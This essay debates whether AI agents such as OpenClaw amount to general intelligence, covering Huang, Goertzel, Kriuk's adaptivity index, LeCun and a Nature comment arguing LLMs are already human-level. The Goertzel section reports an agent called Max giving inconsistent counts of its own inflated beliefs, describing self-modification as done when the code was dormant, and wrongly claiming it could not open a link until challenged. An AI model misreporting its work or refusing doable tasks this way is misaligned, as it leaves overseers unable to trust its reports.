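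Fridman's first wording makes the problem worse, since Huang's job is running Nvidia. No single person could build Nvidia alone, so an agent could fail to do so and still be as general as a person. But Huang was talking about 100,000 agents, and he said elsewhere in the interview that Nvidia has 43,000 employees. If he believed that each agent could do most of what an employee does, he should have given 100,000 of them some chance of building Nvidia. A random crowd of 100,000 people would probably fail too, so the comparison only suggests that he didn't believe this.

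Huang then reassured listeners about their jobs. He said AI had become superhuman at reading medical scans, yet the number of radiologists grew because reading scans is only one task within the job. He expected Nvidia to employ more software engineers for the same reason. The distinction is sensible, but it counts against his claim, because if an agent can take over a task but not the whole job, it falls short of what Fridman asked for.

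R&D World rightly called Huang's working definition "modest", but Fridman's was demanding. Hardly anyone has founded a billion-dollar company, so nearly every human would fail Fridman's test. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, objected that nobody agrees on what AGI means and that recent research papers say it has not been reached. The lack of agreement matters less here, because Huang had accepted Fridman's definition and then weakened it.

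Huang also had a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and an agent that runs every half hour uses far more computing than a chatbot that runs only when someone asks it a question. He had recently told a television interviewer that OpenClaw was "definitely the next ChatGPT", according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*.

### Goertzel's missing brain

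Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that early users called the program "AI with hands". Goertzel later called it "amazing hands for a brain" that does not yet exist. He agrees that the intelligence is not in OpenClaw itself, but he doesn't think today's language models are an adequate brain either.

Two of the limitations Goertzel raised are the lack of memory between sessions and of reasoning that holds up over a long task. A reader who had built his own agent replied that the first is "solvable with architecture". His agent kept notes in layered memory files, much as OpenClaw does. This was not true episodic memory (the recollection of particular events), but it was good enough for projects lasting several days. A framework can therefore compensate for forgetting, at least for facts that fit in a note, such as a client's dislike of phone calls. It cannot as easily fix the underlying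 limit on learning, because a model that is bad at negotiating will still be bad at it after reading its notes about the last failure.

The same reader thought sustained reasoning was harder, because long tasks still needed a human to check on them. Both the framework and the model can be at fault here. Careless compaction can remove the plan from the context window, and a better framework would keep it there. But in OpenClaw only the model can detect when the plan has stopped making sense, so better models could reduce this limitation without any change to the framework.

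Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes his own project, OmegaClaw, an agent that copies OpenClaw's basic structure but rebuilds it in a programming language designed for programs that modify themselves. OmegaClaw stores its knowledge in Hyperon, a system his group has developed for years, as explicit statements that the agent can inspect, revise and reason from. An ordinary language model still handles the conversation. Goertzel lists several things that OmegaClaw lacks, including the ability to create new concepts and sophisticated control over which lines of reasoning to pursue. He presumably thinks OpenClaw lacks them too, and adding a memory file or changing a permission setting would not supply them. In his design, they would come from a third component that is neither a language model nor a framework in the usual sense.

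His evidence for this approach is a conversation with the first OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick. Goertzel gave Max a mathematical paper, which language models had largely written under his direction, about when honesty benefits an agent that can modify itself. Max objected that the proof assumed an agent could detect its own false beliefs. It cited an earlier session in which it had tried to state seven beliefs about itself honestly, and a colleague's challenge had exposed errors it could not find alone. Goertzel accepted the point and added a theorem. Roughly, if an agent's checks reveal none of its hidden contradictions, no penalty for dishonesty will make it avoid them. The checks must therefore run on a schedule, not only when the agent suspects a problem.

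The objection was good, but the record behind it is inconsistent. Max first reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only the outside challenge had caught them. It later reported that the challenge had caught two, and used that number to estimate a quantity in the theorem. In his subtitle, Goertzel credits the agent with reprogramming itself, yet Max described the new auditing code as validated but "dormant", and not running in its continuous loop. Max had also insisted that it could not open a Google Drive link, and opened it only after Goertzel pushed back.

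It is also unclear how much Hyperon contributed. A language model in plain OpenClaw might have raised the same objection if given the same paper and notes on the same episode. Goertzel reports a stronger impression of "a there there" with OmegaClaw than with ordinary agents, but that is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. He writes that Max is "definitely not human-level AGI yet", and he worries about the people he meets who are convinced that their OpenClaw agents are conscious and their best friends.

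Goertzel also has a stake in the diagnosis that language models lack a reasoning component, because his organisations offer one. He leads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, and he and Shapira discuss the economy of an associated crypto token in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. In February 2026 he designed HyperClaw, a layer for coordinating language models with symbolic reasoners, according to Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*. His *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* mentions OmegaClaw's breakthroughs while seeking partners and "aligned capital". However, his standard for AGI dates from the 2000s, so he did not invent it to fit OpenClaw. He is also not pessimistic about AGI, which he expects in 2029.

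### Useful agents and specialised ones

*Agents Unleashed* says most bluntly that agents are "not there yet, or anywhere close" to AGI, but its argument is mainly about the forum Moltbook, and it neither defines AGI nor proposes a test for it. One example in the article deserves more attention than the forum. A user said that his agent had registered a phone number by itself, connected it to a voice service, waited until morning and called him to ask "What's up?" If a log confirmed that nobody had set up the steps, this would be improvisation across several tools, like Steinberger's voice message in Marrakesh. It would still be far from AGI on most definitions, but more than GPT-3 could do.

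DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build with AI, so it benefits from interest in agents as practical tools. The article's conclusion suits its business, since it calls agents immensely useful while dismissing the grander claims. But the article also warns about exposed passwords and malicious skills, which could discourage readers from using agents.

Steinberger told a podcast in February that he preferred specialised intelligence to general intelligence. Briefly's *OpenClaw creator makes a case for 'specialized intelligence' over superintelligence* quotes him asking whether one human being could make an iPhone or go to space. People do such things by specialising in groups, and he thought AI should do the same. Lobstercast's *OpenClaw Creator* (2026) instead attributes the comparison to the host and says Steinberger agreed with it. Y Combinator's *OpenClaw And The Future Of Personal AI Agents*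 (2026) names the host as Raphael Schaad.

This argument is about how to organise AI and doesn't show that the models are narrow. In Lobstercast's account, the comparison even starts from the premise that the models already have "generalized intelligence". A surgeon is a specialist, but she could have trained as a lawyer and can still book a holiday, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. An agent that does only tax returns because its owner gave it that job is more like the surgeon, provided the same model could do other jobs.

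Steinberger's preference also suited his project, since running many cooperating agents requires software like OpenClaw. But eight days after the podcast came out, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI, which openly aims to build AGI.

### Evidence that would change their minds

Huang's answer implies that one billion-dollar company would be enough, even a short-lived one. A fair test of ability would require counting the agents that failed, recording what their owners contributed, and checking whether the successful agent could do it again with a different product.

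An experimenter can check whether a system meets Goertzel's old requirement for AGI, that it work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, without knowing how the system is built. His later writing puts more weight on an agent's ability to examine and change its own workings, and he doubts that a benchmark can settle questions about honesty and self-deception, so a high score might not persuade him. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter does not say what evidence would change its verdict, although its comparison with GPT-3 suggests that more fluent text would not. Steinberger might give up his preference for specialised agents if one general agent regularly outperformed a team of them, but that result would be evidence about how to design agents rather than about whether they are AGI, and the specialists might be general models too.

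A viral app would probably not convince Goertzel that an agent is AGI, since the agent could build one by recombining thousands of similar apps from its training data. An agent that worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game and sold nothing would meet Goertzel's older requirement but not Fridman's definition.

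## The argument that today's models are still narrow

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter dismissed the idea that agents are AGI but didn't define AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph Boris Kriuk published independently in May 2026, defines narrowness and applies the definition to large language models. Kriuk concludes that every AI system in commercial use is narrow, no matter how many things it can do.

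Kriuk doesn't accept language as a single domain, so he looks at who adjusts the system when circumstances change. He calls a system narrow in a given setting if, whenever a change in the setting calls for new behaviour, a person has to alter the system because it does not alter itself. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customer complaints and then starts selling in Portugal. It counts towards narrowness if an engineer has to write new instructions before the model can sort the Portuguese complaints, but not if the model handles the new language and the local rules on returns by itself.

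Kriuk accepts that, under this definition, a very capable system can be very narrow. He also describes a program that can only solve partial differential equations (the equations physicists use for heat, waves and fluids) but chooses its own methods and step sizes. By his definition, that program is less narrow within its field than a chatbot that writes poetry and debugs code, though most people would say the opposite. He uses "narrow" to mean something like "dependent on people for adjustment", which makes his verdict on language models much less surprising.

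### Putting a number on the help a system needs

Kriuk measures this dependence with an "adaptivity index":

α(S, T) = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

S is the system and T is the range of tasks we are judging it on. h is the average number of settings a person must choose to use the system on one of those tasks. Kriuk's settings include prompt templates and the choice of which documents to give the model. h_max is the same number for a rival system that specialists have tuned by hand for that one task. ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the rival's, averaged over the tasks. The index is 1 if the system needs no human settings and matches the rival's performance, and 0 if it needs as much tuning as the rival or doesn't work at all.

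Kriuk says that a system needing a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one needing ten. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* gives no scores for real systems, so a worked example has to assume values for h_max and ρ. This example counts each intervention as one setting and assumes that the first system performs as well as the specialist and the second performs 80% as well. Kriuk says a typical applied project rarely involves fewer than fifty decisions and sometimes involves more than several hundred, so 200 and 500 are both reasonable guesses for h_max.

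| | h | ρ | α if h_max = 200 | α if h_max = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System needing a hundred interventions | 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| System needing ten interventions | 10 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

If h_max is 200, the system that needs ten interventions scores (1 − 10/200) × 0.8 = 0.76, well ahead of the other system. If h_max is 500, it falls slightly behind, although neither system has changed. The index therefore can't rank two systems reliably until someone has counted the hand-tuned rival's settings, and Kriuk doesn't explain how to choose that rival for a task like "run my inbox".

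He later restates the index as a weighted average over all of a system's settings. Each setting scores 0 if a person chose it and 1 if the system chose it after examining the task, and important settings get more weight. A program with only ten settings, all chosen by people, scores 0 on this average but 0.95 on the original formula, with h_max at 200 and full performance. Kriuk calls the original "intentionally crude" and recommends the later form mainly for comparing versions of a system. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it means his verdict on present models rests on his description of them rather than on a measurement.

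### Why language models come out as narrow

Kriuk argues that to bridge the gap between narrow and general AI, a system must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without a person redesigning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. He thinks foundation models (large models, such as LLMs, that people adapt to many uses) fully meet the first requirement. They only partly meet the second, he argues, because people still write the prompts, choose the data for further training and decide what the model should look up. "The human has been moved, not removed," he writes. He thinks they barely meet the third, because a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would solve the problem better.

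That description fits a chatbot inside a company's hand-built system better than it fits an agent. An OpenClaw agent decides what to search for, which skill to open and what to write in its memory files, all decisions that Kriuk assigns to people. The point about decision trees is also much weaker once a model can write and run code. The agent can build a decision tree, train it on the user's data and report the result, much as a statistician would, even though its own network doesn't become a decision tree.

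Other parts of his argument are stronger. Further training on new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones. A model also has no standard way to detect a change in the kind of work it receives, so if the change is detected, it is usually by the surrounding software or an engineer.

The answer also depends on which settings we count. In one chapter of *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk says that a system may have fixed internal constants as long as nobody has to retune them for each task, and he accepts learning from examples in the prompt as self-adjustment. An LLM does fairly well by that standard, because the same weights can translate a letter and debug a program. In a later chapter, he says that a full count must include every default, including those chosen years ago and since forgotten. An LLM does very poorly by that standard, because people made hundreds of choices in building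 it. Kriuk needs the strict count to reach his conclusion about foundation models, but the lenient one is closer to what a user would mean by a system that needs little help.

### People need instructions too

A new employee also needs accounts, training and corrections, and nobody calls her intelligence narrow. Kriuk comes closest to answering this objection when he compares AI systems with the human nervous system. He says the nervous system is far more complicated than any AI system but leaves much less for an outsider to configure, because evolution built in most of the configuration. But a surgeon has also spent about twenty years studying what her teachers chose. If we count every default in a language model as configuration, we should probably count her teachers' choices too. Kriuk does allow a field's shared background to be left out of the count, but that could also exclude much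 of what goes into training a model.

In Kriuk's ideal, the user supplies the objective and the system handles the rest. An intervention should therefore mean an instruction about how to do the task, such as "the supplier changed its name in March, so search for both names", and not one about what the user wants, such as "save last month's electricity bill". People also need plenty of instructions about how to do the work when they start a job, but a new clerk might ask ten such questions in the first week and two in the tenth, without repeating the old ones. A model's weights stay fixed, so it needs the same help again unless the answer is in a file that the framework loads. This repeated need for help is a better reason to call present models narrow than the number of instructions they need on the first day.

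Anthropic reports that in its own staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that people interrupted less only because they had stopped checking. But these are one company's figures about its own product, and they cover only programming. They also include only corrections made during the work, not the set-up before it, which is a large part of what Kriuk wants to eliminate.

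### Agents that write their own skills

If the remaining help consists of know-how, an agent might depend less on people by writing that know-how down itself. OpenClaw's skills are files that contain such know-how, and other agent frameworks use a similar format. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these files help by running 18 combinations of model and framework on 87 tasks from fields such as natural science, finance and office work. On average, the agents completed 33.9% of the tasks without skills and 50.5% with skills written by people.

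On three of the combinations, the agents first wrote their own skills and then worked with only those. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than they did with no skills. Li and colleagues traced the loss to several causes: sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, sometimes it put effort into writing that should have gone into the task, and sometimes it wrote a file that stated errors as fact. These results support Kriuk's argument, because human know-how made a large difference and the agents couldn't replace it at the first attempt.

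Agents can apparently develop skills through practice instead of relying on human-written ones. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted practice tasks, read the record of what went wrong, then wrote and tested one or two revised versions of the skill. A separate reviewer, which couldn't see the agent's reasoning, accepted or rejected each version. The agent also improved its method for revising skills, which is itself a skill. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna succeeded 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills and 56.4% with human-written ones. When Tao and colleagues left out the step in which the agent improves its own method, the rate fell to 55.9%, so that step accounts for the whole lead over human-written skills.

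Kriuk warns that automation often moves human decisions elsewhere without reducing them, and he wants the count to include the design of the automatic procedure. Suppose that writing a skill by hand takes eight decisions and building the optimiser takes 50. For 83 tasks, people would make 664 decisions by hand but only 50 with the optimiser. However, the optimiser also needs an automatic test for each task, and the agent doesn't control the scoring. If people make another six decisions to design each test, the total rises to 548 and most of the saving disappears. Many office jobs have no such test. A program can check whether a calculation gives the right total much more easily than whether a letter to an angry customer was tactful.

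So an agent can lower its own count, and by Kriuk's reasoning this makes it less narrow, even though its weights haven't changed. How far this can go probably depends on how many kinds of work people can score automatically.

### How narrow is narrow?

Kriuk states without qualification that every deployed system is narrow, which is hard to reconcile with his statements that foundation models are "(mostly) narrow" and that narrowness comes in degrees. Taken literally, his definition counts a system as narrow only if a person must adjust it for *every* relevant change, so a system that handles even one change unaided is not narrow. If Steinberger's account is accurate, his agent in Marrakesh was not narrow in this sense, because it handled a kind of message that nobody had prepared it for. Kriuk can hardly have intended this reading, since one lucky exception would then keep almost any program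 from counting as narrow.

Treating narrowness as a matter of degree avoids the problem, but then calling all of today's models narrow requires a cut-off. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* sets out five levels of maturity without giving the scores that separate them. The argument therefore supports comparisons, such as that an agent that finds its own documents is less narrow than a chatbot that needs someone to paste them in, but not the conclusion that all of today's models are narrow.

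Kriuk would not consider a system AGI even if it needed no adjustment. He calls such a system adaptive, and says that general intelligence would also require forming new abstractions, checking its picture of the world against reality, and setting its own goals. The last requirement is demanding and goes beyond Gubrud's definition, which required a machine that could run a mine. A human manager can do that job well without setting her own goals.

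### LeCun's case that people are specialised too

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagrees with Kriuk that "general intelligence" is a meaningful goal. In a podcast interview described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to humans. His example was chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play.

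*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so we find walking easy and long division hard, while the reverse is true for computers. The paper uses chess to answer the common objection that humans can at least learn to specialise in anything. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can quite easily write a program that beats him. We call him good at chess only because we compare him with other humans.

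The chess example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how well people do one task, and the dispute is about how many kinds of task they can do. Carlsen loses to computers, but unlike Deep Blue he can also cook, read a contract and learn a new card game from a page of rules. Abilities that people can't learn to a high level are better evidence that human abilities are limited in range, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals have.

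Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

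Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are limited, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. A rule labels each of those sets of answers yes or no, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. No brain could represent more than a sliver of them. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern and nobody would want to learn them, so being unable to memorise them is an odd reason to call people specialised.

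Hassabis's criterion has the opposite fault, since it is too broad. An old home computer with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and nobody thinks old home computers were generally intelligent. Hassabis himself says that foundation models meet the criterion, as brains do. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that a month later, at Davos, he called today's AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. So he must require more of AGI than the ability to learn anything in principle, presumably the ability to learn it well enough with the time and data available. That requirement is much closer to LeCun's position than their exchange suggests. The stronger part of Hassabis's reply is his example of the invention of chess, which shows that people can extend their abilities far beyond what evolution prepared them for.

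### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this intelligence if it could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call such intelligence general.

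They base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result they summarise as meaning that no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does well by making assumptions that suit the problem, but those assumptions make it worse on other kinds of problem. From this, they infer that a system built only to predict how proteins fold should do so better than one that must also fold laundry. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern, while the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. For example, skill at reading helps with both law and medicine. They also accept that a broad model can match a specialist if it sends different tasks to different parts of itself, as some large models already do. A system can therefore be broad even if its parts are specialised.

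The paper also expresses doubt that the current type of language model will get there. These models produce output piece by piece, and LeCun has argued that the errors accumulate. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* pieces are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. The second assumption fails when an agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, or when it checks the phone after every tap, as ClawMobile did. Li and colleagues note that programming agents now sustain tasks that would take a person up to ten hours, which would be very hard to explain if errors could not be repaired.

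Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions of AGI for relying on a human selection of tasks, but they limit their own definition to tasks that have "utility". They acknowledge that they have not defined utility, and mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates, both of which are also human selections. Without some such limit, the definition would include all the patternless rules, and no system could meet it.

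### If LeCun is right

If human intelligence is specialised, today's models may well be narrow, but that alone does not place them below people. Any finite system is narrow compared with the space of all possible problems. Critics who call language models narrow therefore have to say which tasks the models cannot do and why those tasks matter. LeCun's argument weakens the unqualified claim that models are "still narrow" as much as it weakens the claim that AGI has arrived.

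The distinction between narrow and general intelligence can be useful even if no intelligence is fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel thought human intelligence was limited too, but they still spoke of AGI because "general" can mean broad compared with the range of things people do. Deep Blue covers a small part of that range, and a language model covers a large but uneven part. Models also do some things that people don't, and can't do some things that people do. On this reading, the difference between narrow and general is one of degree, measured against human work. This is a limited, human-centered standard, but it's the one employers and governments need when they ask what AI agents can take over.

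LeCun's complaint about language models is more about learning than breadth. Later in 2026, according to The Decoder, he argued that solving a new problem without prior training is a sign of intelligence, while knowledge and practised skills are not. Kriuk also cares about how a system handles something new, but he uses different measures. For example, a model that learned an unfamiliar filing system from three examples, which an engineer had spent a morning choosing, would do well on speed and poorly on independence. An agent that worked the system out alone after 4,000 failed attempts would be slow but independent, and Kriuk says explicitly that he would prefer it. An employer might reasonably prefer the first, especially if the failed attempts involved real files.

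## The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

LeCun doubts that even people have general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assume that people have it and argue that today's LLMs do too. The journal Nature invited the article as a comment, so it presents an argument rather than a new experiment. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, and had discussed the question for about a year at the University of California, San Diego. They mention the view that general intelligence does not exist, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

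### From people to machines

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They take this to require enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth means having abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those areas, so it is much the same as level. They do not say how much of each is enough. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and instead rely on the clear cases of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

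Much of the argument consists of rejecting requirements that people would also fail. A general intelligence need not be perfect or superintelligent. EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* argues that even Einstein and Marie Curie would fail a test that demanded expertise in every field. Nor does a general intelligence need every ability. An octopus can move its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because we can't. A general intelligence also need not work like a human mind.

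These points are reasonable, but they change the comparison. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" could easily mean everything people can do collectively. Chen and colleagues end up comparing an LLM with one person, who may know no chemistry and speak only one language. That person could still learn chemistry, and a comparison of present abilities leaves this out.

We infer other people's intelligence from what they do, without looking inside their heads. If a new colleague repairs a program she has never seen before, we conclude that she understands it, because luck would be a much worse explanation. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines in the same way, by accumulating evidence instead of waiting for one decisive test.

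Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. The first includes passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation and doing simple reasoning. The second, expert level, covers gold-medal results in international olympiads, doctoral exam problems in several fields, complex programming and fluency in dozens of languages. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, or consistently beating the best experts in many fields. They say LLMs have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because people don't meet it either. Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

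Most of the items in the first two tiers are short and self-contained. An olympiad problem, for example, includes all the information the solver needs and takes a few hours at most. Running an office for a month also requires practical reasoning, but nothing in the tiers resembles it. The agent's failure in Summer Yue's inbox suggests that success at short, self-contained tasks doesn't guarantee success at work like running an office.

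Chen and colleagues also have to explain why so many experts disagree. In a March 2025 survey, 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of being displaced and commercial interests. Vague definitions are a plausible explanation, since a researcher could accept everything Chen and colleagues say about olympiads and still answer "unlikely" because her definition of AGI includes learning on the job. The other two explanations are about the researchers' motives, which don't determine whether they are right.

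### The Turing-test experiment

For evidence about conversation, Chen and colleagues rely on an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by Jones and Bergen (2025). (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Chen's co-author Leon Bergen.) Each participant typed messages to two unseen partners, a person and an AI system, for five minutes and then had to say which was the person. Undergraduates and paid online participants completed 1,023 of these tests.

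Some of the models received a persona prompt, which told them to play a human character with a particular way of writing. The table shows how often participants picked the AI system as the human. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple rules.

| System | With persona prompt | Without persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

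Participants had to pick one partner as the human, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so participants picked the real person only 27% of the time. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems scored at least 50% when suitably prompted. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* adds that a separate replication used 15-minute conversations.

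Earlier versions of the experiment gave each participant only one partner to judge, so their percentages are not comparable with these. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), participants judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and judged actual humans to be human in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% and 67%.

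The result is solid, but its connection to intelligence is doubtful. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, even though it can write working programs and ELIZA can't. In the 2023 experiment, participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Benjamin Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". People also wrote the persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's score, and by Kriuk's standard, this kind of human set-up makes a system narrow.

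Chen and colleagues could make their case without this evidence, because conversation belongs only to their first tier. The expert tier matters more to their case and does not depend on fooling anyone.

### Objections that deny the breadth or the depth

Critics have long called LLMs "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on anything truly new. Chen and colleagues reply that current models solve new, unpublished mathematical problems, and that training a model on code improves its reasoning in other areas. They complain that defenders of the parrot theory accept each success and then predict that models will fail at the next step.

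Briggs argues in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that a straight line fitted to some data points also gives an answer for a value nobody has measured, yet nobody thinks the line is intelligent. He is right that handling a new input proves little. But the line predicts only the one quantity it was fitted to predict, while the same LLM can attempt a proof, a contract and a travel plan. Briggs would reply that all of this is still code doing what people wrote it to do, which may be true but is no longer an objection to the model's breadth.

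A more damaging complaint is that the models' abilities are brittle. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, published a short reply in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar data. It cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the evidence is presumably using some other clue. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* similarly asks why a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another.

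Chen and colleagues' general reply to complaints about errors is that people have false memories and biases too. A commenter on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, pointed out that a philosophy professor, unlike a model, can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out. Marcus and his co-authors report an experiment that supports this. People and models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This is a good reason to think the models have less depth than their scores suggest, though it doesn't make them narrow.

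The same article also uses economic evidence, which is weaker. It cites studies from 2023 to show that the best systems could reliably do only a small part of a typical job, but that was the year when AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops. It also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the models were very capable.

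Other critics say that LLMs have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one means only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A current LLM correctly predicts that if a glass and then a pillow are dropped on a tiled floor, only the glass will break. This example is too easy, because people have often written about broken glasses. A stronger test would use objects and rules that no one had written about. Still, the reply is sound as an argument about breadth, since a system that predicts well enough in enough situations can do the tasks for which we need a world model.

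One version of the objection that LLMs have no body is that some human tasks require one, so LLMs cannot do them. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They say that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric, in that it refers to what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien may be very intelligent and still fail the definition. Chen and colleagues can avoid this by excluding physical skill from "cognitive", but then their claim covers only intellectual work.

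The other objection is that intelligence requires acting on an environment and adapting to what happens. The example of Hawking does not answer this objection, because he had a body and lived in the world like everyone else. Agents such as OpenClaw's partly meet this requirement, since they respond to feedback, though only from a digital environment.

### Objections that breadth is not enough

Some critics could accept that LLMs do a wide range of tasks well but deny that they are generally intelligent because they have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task, but say that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but speaking only when asked. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, thought this too quickly dismissed a serious position, that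 a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly.

The Oracle example shows that we would call something intelligent even if it lacked autonomy, but not that we would call it *generally* intelligent. An employer would also find an oracle much less useful than a clerk. OpenClaw's heartbeat lets it act without being asked, but the user or the developers still write its checklist.

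LLMs also need far more data than people do to learn, which researchers call low sample efficiency. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. But we would expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game, and that matters more to someone who thinks general intelligence is mainly the ability to learn. The reply therefore works only if the definition of general intelligence leaves out learning, which would also excuse the models' lack of long-term memory.

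The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denying that behaviour could ever settle the question. He first objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular, because the phrase usually means tasks that require intelligence. He also calls the definition too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to rule out pyrite. Feser thinks that mathematics and science are only effects of intelligence, which itself consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

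Chen and colleagues could fix the circularity by replacing "cognitive tasks" with a list of tasks. The point about imitation is harder to answer. Feser argues that we already know LLMs only simulate intelligence, just as we know the stage magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic. Sleight of hand would not produce real magic even if magic existed. He says computer programs respond to the physical form of symbols (syntax) and not to their meaning (semantics), so more data would improve the imitation without producing understanding.

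He takes these terms from Searle, whose best-known example is a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* notes that the example does not straightforwardly apply to LLMs, which have no such rulebook and rely on statistical patterns learned in training. Feser anticipates this objection and says that machine learning also responds only to form.

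Feser's comparison with stage magic assumes what he needs to show. We know what sleight of hand is and why it isn't magic, but we don't know how brains produce understanding. Nerve cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals, and not to what those signals mean. One reader of his blog asked how children learn meanings from only sounds and other people's behaviour. Feser does not answer this question in the blog post, though he defends his position at greater length in his book *Immortal Souls*.

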